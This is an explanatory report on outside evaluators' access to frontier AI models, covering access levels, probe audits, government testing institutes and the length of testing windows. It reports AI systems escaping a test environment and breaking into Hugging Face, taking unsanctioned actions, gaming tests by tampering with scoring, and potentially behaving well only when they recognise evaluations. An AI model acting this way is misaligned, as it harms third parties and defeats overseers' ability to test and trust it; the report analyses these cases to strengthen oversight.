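Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose a scale that covers access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They divide the information into four types: training data, the configuration of the released product, the developer's own tests, and safeguards. They combine model access, information and time into three Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

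| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, developer's statements about its own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, filters' responses | Settings for tools and data, detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
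| AL3 | Activations and other internals, fine-tuning towards any objective, full access to filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. They think developers could offer AL2 now without much security risk, but no developer appeared to have given evaluators more information about training data than AL1 requires. The researchers based the levels on their own reading of an ambiguous Code and had only public information about what developers currently provide.

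The meaning of these labels already varies between papers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but puts the raw chain of thought and the model's standing instructions in AL2 instead of AL1. An evaluator that reports "AL1 access" could have seen the model's reasoning or only its answers, so a list of exactly what the developer provided is more useful than the level.

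### Whether data and computing can replace access

If a developer refuses deeper access, an evaluator might ask for more queries or computing power instead. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can fully replace another. For example, a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) is very hard to find from a model's answers, even if the evaluator has all the training data.

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested how far such trades can go. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied three resources: how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it could learn from, and the probe's size. They ran every combination 64 times and looked for combinations that performed equally well, which would mean that one resource could substitute for another.

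In one audit, Goyal and colleagues used 1,650 small models to measure the average error in probes' estimates of how differently a model treats two groups of people. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes, and larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from access makes sense because the difference between the groups is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor can already see.

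Another audit used probes to detect a developer who cheats by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probes by how often they rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. Scores rose as the probes were given more of the model's internals, including the layer nearest the input.

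The audit most relevant to AI safety was lie detection in four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. On the same scale, probes trained on 3,000 conversations without access to any internal layers scored 0.90 on average. Probes trained on 100 conversations with access to one internal layer scored 0.92, and those with 3,000 conversations and one layer scored 0.98. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Most of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, so a developer might satisfy an evaluator by giving much less than full access.

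But these probes were trained on models instructed to lie, and they did much worse on other kinds of lies. Even with the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For some kinds of lies, more access or more data made the probes less accurate, perhaps because they had fit quirks of the training examples. An evaluator who gets access to a model's internals could therefore still miss important kinds of deception.

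The study supports negotiating over the whole package, but it doesn't show how much of one item would make up for less of another in tests of dangerous abilities. In the study, "compute" means the size of the probe, whereas an evaluator usually needs computing power to run the model for longer or try more ways to elicit an ability. Goyal and colleagues also knew the right answer in every case and could train their probes on it, but an evaluator testing whether a new model can plan a cyberattack has no known answers to train on.

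### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict some kinds of access. If a competitor obtained the weights, it could run the model itself, and the developer could never take them back. Details of the training methods could help a competitor build a similar model. Even ordinary queries carry some risk, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers (distillation). Researchers have also used log-probabilities to work out parts of a commercial model's design. An evaluator that works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

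The Frontier Model Forum says that evaluators should receive only the minimum information they need. It adds that repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and that repeating them exactly may reveal techniques the developer wants to keep secret. Developers also need staff to set up and supervise secure access, and Charnock and colleagues note that the people with the right experience may not have time.

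Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts, including some from developers, and rated the risks of each type of access. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an attacker could insert a backdoor or remove safeguards. Ordinary queries and evaluation results were the least dangerous overall. The ratings are expert judgements, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

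Hurel and colleagues' closest example of a leak through outside researchers is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model and the weights appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta had given out the model itself, which developers can avoid by providing access through an API. Hurel and colleagues also cite a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets, but developers run that risk with their own staff too. They cite no case of a safety evaluator leaking or stealing a closed model.

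Several safeguards would answer much of the developers' case:

- **Theft of weights:** the model stays on the developer's servers, and evaluators study its internals through an API or in a secure environment that blocks copying.
- **Distillation:** the developer limits and logs queries, and the contract forbids using the answers to train another model.
- **Stolen or forgotten accounts:** evaluators log in with hardware security keys, and their credentials expire automatically.
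- **Careless handling:** evaluators screen their staff, destroy data when they finish and report any breach.
- **Staff time:** the developer appoints one person to coordinate the evaluation, and both sides start from standard terms.

Security measures also have drawbacks. Some secure environments are still awkward to use and slow for large computations, and logging shows the developer what the evaluator is testing. In the scheme that Hurel and colleagues propose, the developer alone runs all the technical controls, so better security can also give the developer more control over the evaluation.

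Security is a strong reason to refuse evaluators a copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse to show them the chain of thought or let them query a helpful-only version of the model, since neither requires the model to leave the developer's servers. A developer that refuses either of these on security grounds should explain why the usual safeguards wouldn't be enough.

### Testing without the developer's involvement

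An evaluator can avoid negotiating by waiting until a model is public. In METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) and *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), the testers had no affiliation with DeepSeek and used copies of its models on another company's servers.

In June 2025 METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models in a similar way. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks and used the results to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. DeepSeek's newest model had a time horizon of about 31 minutes (uncertainty range 13 to 64 minutes). OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had reached about 39 minutes. METR concluded that the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024.

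METR didn't need permission to run these tests or publish the results, and anyone who doubts them can download the same weights and repeat the tests. Evaluators with the weights can also fine-tune a model and examine its internals, which is more than developers have usually allowed with closed models.

Although METR had the right to examine everything, its tests weren't thorough. It spent only about one working day on elicitation for each model, and it had trouble giving one Qwen model a larger token budget because the hosting service was unreliable. The scores may therefore understate what the models could do. METR also had no internal test results, training details or other help from the developers.

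The results also came too late to affect the decision to release, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. For a closed model, the evaluator would have only a customer account, which usually doesn't show the chain of thought and which the developer could close. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Testing without the developer's cooperation is therefore a poor substitute for pre-deployment access to closed models, though it is a good check on open ones.

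### How dependence on access affects the results

A developer's terms can narrow an outside investigation. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

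Agreeing on questions in advance can help a small team use six days well and stops the developer from narrowing the inquiry later, but it also makes it harder to follow an unexpected lead. The investigators could study what had happened, but without access to the model they couldn't recreate the situation, change one detail and see whether the agents still attacked, so they were less likely to find out why the attacks happened.

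When evaluators can't check something, they may have to rely on what the developer tells them. In 2025 OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues class this kind of yes-or-no statement as the minimum level of disclosure. The statement could be true even if OpenAI's tests had revealed a problem that METR never looked for. The full test reports would have let METR check for this. METR (2026) also relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

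Readers should check whether the evaluator tested the version that the developer released, and which facts came from the developer. METR helps readers do this in its review of Anthropic's risk report by trying to mark each conclusion that draws on non-public evidence. Evaluators could also help by listing the access they requested but didn't receive, though confidentiality can prevent this. METR warns its staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal confidential information. If a report doesn't mention any missing access, readers can't assume that the evaluator got all the access it wanted.

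## How government institutes obtain access

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, see unreleased models because developers agree to show them. Neither the British nor the American government has passed a law requiring developers to hand over their models. The European Union, by contrast, has given its AI Office a legal power to demand access.

### The American agreements

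OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first formal agreements with the American institute in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how two parties intend to cooperate. The institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the company on research into measuring and reducing risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

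Access before release gives a developer time to fix the problems an institute finds. Access after release is useful because a model can become more capable when the developer connects it to new tools or outsiders find better ways to use it. The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds that tests of released models provide a baseline for judging new ones.

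CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, announced in 2024, to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Neither announcement included Meta, which also trains advanced models.

The fullest public description of the terms is *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, some of which may take place in classified settings. This gives CAISI an advantage over private evaluators, who usually can't use secret information about weapons or foreign hackers to design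 a test.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST gave no breakdown by developer, so the evaluations could be spread very unevenly across companies.

The published terms don't specify how early a developer must submit a model or require it to submit every model. They also don't allow CAISI to delay a launch. The agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a developer decides for itself how to respond to a warning.

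### Britain's early promises

The British arrangement began at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers and several governments agreed to work together on testing new models before release. The agreement was not legally binding and did not specify which models it covered or how much access the developers would give.

In April 2024 Politico reported that developers had largely failed to give the British institute early access to their models. OpenAI and Meta had not given it access to new models they were preparing to launch, and Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models that March without the institute testing them first. Only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to pre-release testing, for its Gemini models.

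Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice, and that the company was working with the institute on how to do it. Companies also worried that other countries would demand whatever they gave Britain. These difficulties were real, since nobody had settled how long the tests would take or what would happen if they revealed a danger, but the developers could have foreseen most of them when they made the promise.

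Access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models improved within months. Anthropic gave the British institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of that model, and then OpenAI's o1, before their release.

The British government has since signed public memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These mention cooperation with the institute but also cover matters such as using the companies' products in public services. They are not legally binding, so the institute could not sue for access if a developer stopped providing its models.

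### Whether the law now requires access

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the federal government. It did not require them to hand over the models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

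Developers don't have to take part. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licences or permits for releasing models. The law firm Taft reports in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the original proposal gave the government 90 days. The final version allowed 30, after the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive.

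The order also gives CAISI only a minor role. The Treasury, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency lead the work and consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. These centres don't depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities, so the need for secrecy isn't a good reason to exclude them. But they also work for the same security agencies, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government.

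The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework but disclosed neither the document nor the start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Without the text, the public can't tell what developers agree to by joining, or whether they can leave without consequences.

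In October 2026 Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The government would learn about incidents after they happened, but institutes wouldn't get models to test. The White House Accord, a safety pact between the administration and leading developers, is voluntary.

Even so, refusing the American government could hurt a developer's business. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also controls exports. In June 2026 it stopped foreign users from getting Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because it was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department lifted the restrictions by the end of the month after a national security review. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier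 AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

These events show that the American government can delay a model's distribution, even though CAISI can't block a launch. They don't give CAISI a right to test anything, but a developer might hesitate to refuse a voluntary request from an office whose parent department can cut off the developer's foreign customers.

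### Models withheld from the British institute

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, though American testing organisations did receive it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) calls this the first time the company had bypassed the institute, but Politico's account of the Claude 3 release suggests an earlier case.

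Anthropic said that the model was available only to certain American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. The British institute could not test the model as an ordinary customer because Anthropic had not put it on general sale. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute was still working closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

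Later in the month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been US policy for every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request applied to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

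The security argument has some force, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could expose flaws in government systems, and the fewer people who have it, the more time there is to fix them. But according to Jones, the British institute also tested OpenAI's Astra in the week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "critical". American testers may already have finished with Astra, or the policy may have been less uniform than the official suggested.

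On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, so developers could again give the British institute early access without displeasing the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) treats this as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. This or a future administration could make the request again, and the British institute has no contract or law it could use to resist.

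When a system card leaves out the British institute, the reason may lie with a government rather than the developer. Readers can check whether the card says who was offered the model and when. If the developer gives no reason for an absence, that alone doesn't show that it was hiding a bad result.

### The European power to demand access

The EU's AI Act can require companies to give a public authority access to their models. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model to check whether a company is obeying the rules, if the documents the Office has obtained aren't enough to tell. The Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate whether they pose serious risks across the EU, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of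 independent scientists.

Before starting an evaluation, the Office consults a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can then request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline, and warn the company about possible fines. It may appoint outside experts to do the testing. Before requesting access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company explains its own tests and safeguards. This could make a formal request unnecessary.

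A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Neither the British nor the American institute has comparable powers.

Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including Article 92, took effect only on 2 August 2026. The AI Office does not appear to have used Article 92 publicly so far, but four months is a short time to build a case, and a company may well give the Office what it wants informally once it knows a formal request could follow.

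The power is also less useful before a release than it may seem. The Act generally exempts research and development on a model that isn't yet on the EU market, so a developer could argue that the Office has to wait. The British and American institutes have no right to a model, but they have often tested one while the developer could still change it. The AI Office can insist on access, though perhaps only after people have started using the model. (The EU's Code of Practice, which covers access for private evaluators, is a separate arrangement.)

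Another advantage of voluntary access is that a willing developer can offer help that a lawyer would not think to demand, such as lending engineers, explaining strange results and preparing a version of the model without safeguards. A company responding to a legal order might supply only what the order specifies. The best arrangement would probably combine routine cooperation before release with a legal power to compel access when cooperation fails. The events of September 2026 show why voluntary access isn't enough by itself.

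### Whether public money makes an institute independent

Britain's AI Security Institute claims independence for itself in measured terms. *Early lessons* says that outside evaluations will often have legitimacy because the evaluator is independent and has no conflicts of interest, including when it chooses which risks to test. The institute also describes evaluators as constructive partners to developers, and it doesn't think the science is advanced enough for an evaluator to certify that a model is safe.

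As a partner, the institute gives developers feedback. For example, it can describe an attack that gets past a model's safeguards, or a subject on which the model answers plainly harmful requests. Keeping this feedback private at first makes sense, since publishing a working attack would help anyone who wanted to use it. But the public may never learn how bad the problem was or whether the developer fixed it.

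CAISI has a similar double role. When it announced the May 2026 agreements, its director, Chris Fall, described its work as independent measurement. In the same announcement, NIST called CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems and said the agreements would help the government understand the state of international competition in AI. An office that is supposed to help American companies and measure their lead may find it awkward to publish a damaging report about one of them.

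Public money frees an institute from needing developers' fees, but politicians set its budget, and developers can lobby them. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, carried by ABC News, 2026). OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want a stronger tester, and CAISI clearly needs the money, but a developer could also lobby for cuts later.

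The institutes have also been selective about what they publish. When the British institute reported its tests of four large language models in May 2024, it identified them only by colour. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation that named the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Like METR, it could test DeepSeek's models without permission because they were downloadable. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The findings may well have been correct, but an American agency can more easily criticise a Chinese company than an American one whose next model it hopes to test.

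CAISI later stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Until it resumes, the public cannot know whether its private findings about American models are reassuring.

The British institute has a better recent record. On 4 August 2026 it published an account of a test in which Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions and affected real people and organisations. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic had provided the model without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. It came out in October alongside a further report from the institute.

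The incident reflected badly on both the model and the test, so the institute deserves credit for reporting it, though it would have been hard to keep quiet because it involved outsiders. Four weeks after the first report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without the institute's involvement. The White House's request explains this better than retaliation would, and Anthropic later published its own investigation of the incident.

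Political control is a more serious concern at CAISI than at the British institute. The administration hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre now has an acting director and a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers. One adviser is Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office asked developers to withhold their models from the British institute.

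Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. The president's backing would make it easier for the centre to get models from reluctant developers, but harder to publish a result that contradicted the president's claims about American AI.

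The British institute also faces such pressure because it is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to ministers who also want AI companies to invest in Britain. A law could give the institute a separate board, a budget fixed for several years and the right to publish without a minister's approval. It would still need developers to give it access to their models, or a legal power to compel them, like Article 92 of the EU AI Act.

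## Testing within a short window

Once a developer agrees to provide a model, the developer's launch plan usually determines how long outside evaluators have to test it. Developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, and evaluators have to deliver their results in time for the system card. This leaves them the days between when a version worth testing is ready and that deadline. If training runs late and the launch date stays the same, they have less time.

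### What has to fit before the release

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR makes one of its standard measurements. Staff first set up secure access to the model and fix problems with an unfamiliar API. They then do elicitation on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Finally, they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all.

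The runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because its systems break or a task turns out to be faulty. METR then checks the runs for cheating by the model, using both software and staff, and several people review the suspicious ones before it calculates a score. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, even though METR has already written the tasks. The evaluator must also write a report and give the developer time to read it.

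Reviewing a model's test runs can greatly change the result. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if these attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. When METR excluded these attempts, it estimated 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. An evaluator with no time to read transcripts could have published one of them without realising how much it depended on the scoring.

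Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators given three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. Evaluators can still use their existing tools to find obvious problems, but a new kind of model may need new tests.

### The complaints of April 2025

OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025. METR said it had evaluated them in a "relatively short time" and with only "simple agent scaffolds", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. It also said that testing before deployment was not enough by itself to manage risk.

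According to OpenAI's system card for the two models, METR's work lasted 15 days, while METR's report gives three weeks. The figures would agree if OpenAI counted working days. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, OpenAI said the longest continuous access it had given outsiders was more than two weeks, which fits either figure.

The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), the newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers, and they linked the change to competition. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeated the newspaper's report that OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke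 replied that the company balanced speed with thoroughness.

The report combined internal and outside testing, so it doesn't show how much time outside testers had lost. METR had less time with some earlier models than with o3. It had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, and said afterward that it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do.

### Documented windows

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that developers and evaluators have published. An AI model did the initial research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could contain mistakes. These are the main ones since late 2024:

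| Model | Release | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
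| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from 7 days for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, but the windows documented for 2026 don't exceed those of late 2025. This isn't a firm trend, because the evaluators differ and many evaluations have no published length. The list also stops in April 2026, and METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes the access OpenAI provided but not how long METR had. Still, the published record doesn't show that windows have kept growing as models have taken on longer tasks, which take more time to run and review.

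An evaluator can respond to a short window by declining to give a verdict. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the model's release on 5 February, and a second on 26 January. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card. Apollo's refusal was more informative than a weak reassurance would have been, but an evaluator that often refuses may lose access to later models.

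### Whether the evaluator tested the released version

Evaluators get more time if they start on an unfinished model, but the developer may then change it. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave its outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but it said METR's evaluation covered the earlier checkpoints. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint.

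Further training can change what a model does, so results from an early checkpoint need some confirmation on the final one. "Pre-deployment testing" could describe a month with an early checkpoint or three days with the final model, so readers should look for the dates of access and for any tests the evaluator repeated on the model that customers received.

### An illustration of what a window can detect

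Suppose an evaluator can keep 25 runs going at once and each takes eight hours. It completes 75 runs a day, so 300 in four days and 1,500 in twenty. It looks for one behaviour, such as the model switching off a monitor, and never sees it.

If the model does this at a rate of *p* per run, the chance of never seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, or about 3/*n*. Four days of runs without seeing it give an upper bound of 1%, and twenty days give 0.2%.

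The longer window makes a large difference for moderately rare behaviour. If the true rate were 0.5%, the evaluator would have a 22% chance of missing the behaviour in 300 runs, but less than a 0.1% chance in 1,500. Even twenty days is too short for very rare behaviour, because lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 400 days at this pace. A model with a bound of 0.2% could still misbehave 2,000 times if customers used it for a million similar tasks.

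Running more tests at once can save some time. With 125 runs going at once, the evaluator in the illustration would finish 1,500 in four days, if the developer allowed it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had higher usage limits than the public but still had a cap. Extra computing does much less to shorten setup, elicitation and human review. After four days of runs, an evaluator with a one-week window might have only three days left for everything else.

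The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are six attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the task, the evaluator has closer to 50 independent observations. This raises the bound from 1% to about 6%.

It also assumes that the test situations represent how people will use the model. In METR's tests of o3, the model tried to cheat in about 1% of all attempts, but in one task, which asked it to make a program run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. An evaluator that happened to leave out such tasks would have greatly underestimated the problem.

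A model that recognises tests violates this second assumption. Apollo Research notes that a model that can deceive and can recognise an evaluation could appear harmless during testing and act differently afterwards. If it behaved well whenever it recognised a test, and recognised all of them, 1,500 clean runs would provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. If it recognised 90% of them, the bound would be 2% instead of 0.2%, because only 150 runs would be informative, and the evaluator usually wouldn't know which ones.

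More time helps with this only if the evaluator uses it to make the tests more realistic or to study the model's reasoning and internals. One way to make tests more realistic is to take the openings of real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. But the developer holds those conversations, so an outside evaluator would need the developer's help.

### The developer's case against delay

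Developers have reasons to keep to their schedule. Charnock and colleagues note that a longer evaluation may postpone a release. Customers then wait longer for a model that could help them, and a competitor may release first. The delay is easier to justify for a large jump in ability than for a minor update.

Testing can also continue after release. UK AISI recommends further tests after significant changes to a model, such as when a developer lets customers fine-tune it. A longer testing window before release could not cover these changes.

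This is a good argument for continuing to test after release, but a weaker one for testing less before it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can later add safeguards or withdraw the model, but by then people may have misused it and customers may rely on it.

A staged release is a reasonable compromise because it exposes fewer people to any undiscovered problem while evaluators keep working. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to "trusted partners" on 26 June 2026, according to R&D World. METR published its evaluation the same day. A staged release would be more useful if the developer promised not to widen access until evaluators had finished.

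### Minimum windows

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. AEF-1, a proposed standard for outside evaluations, says that substantially new systems often need this much time. Of the models in the table, GPT-5 came closest to 20 business days. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but it shared preliminary results on 1 August and may not have had access for the whole period.

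A minimum testing period would save evaluators from having to negotiate for time with a company whose next model they also hope to test. It would also stop developers from favouring whichever evaluator agreed to work fastest. The main difficulty is deciding when the period starts. If access to any checkpoint could start it, a developer could hand over an unfinished model and change it substantially before release. The period should probably start when the evaluator has working access to a version close to the final one, and restart after a major change.

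A longer wait before public release does not reduce risks inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that before a powerful model is launched, staff could misuse it, someone could steal its weights, or it could act against the company's wishes. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against postponing a public release unless the developer also postpones further development and internal use. Otherwise, a company could use a model to build its successor while outsiders are still waiting to see the first model.

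*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting the wait earlier. The developer would give an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Training could continue, because banning it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints. The rule would apply only to model families substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait, and the auditor could make exceptions in emergencies.

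The fingerprint is a clever way to handle changing versions, because even a small change to the weights would produce a different fingerprint. But the developer would do the testing, so outsiders would still need a right of access. A 90-day wait would also be very expensive for a company whose foreign competitors didn't have to follow the rule.

### Early checkpoints

Evaluators could instead start testing during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But its point about timing is sound, since a test just before launch is too late to prevent harm during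 internal use.

Early access also makes a short final window more productive. An evaluator could use an unfinished model to set up its software, fix faulty tasks and find a good scaffold, then spend the last week testing the version the developer intends to release. This would take some of the developer's staff time but needn't delay the launch. Early access seems the best immediate improvement, provided the evaluator keeps enough time to investigate anything the final version does differently.

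### Periodic assessment of the company

An evaluator can assess a developer at regular intervals, whether or not it is about to release anything. METR now lists two such exercises separately from its model evaluations, one from February to March 2026, which produced the *Frontier Risk Report*, and another from August to October. They cover risks from the models a company uses internally, along with its monitoring and incident response.

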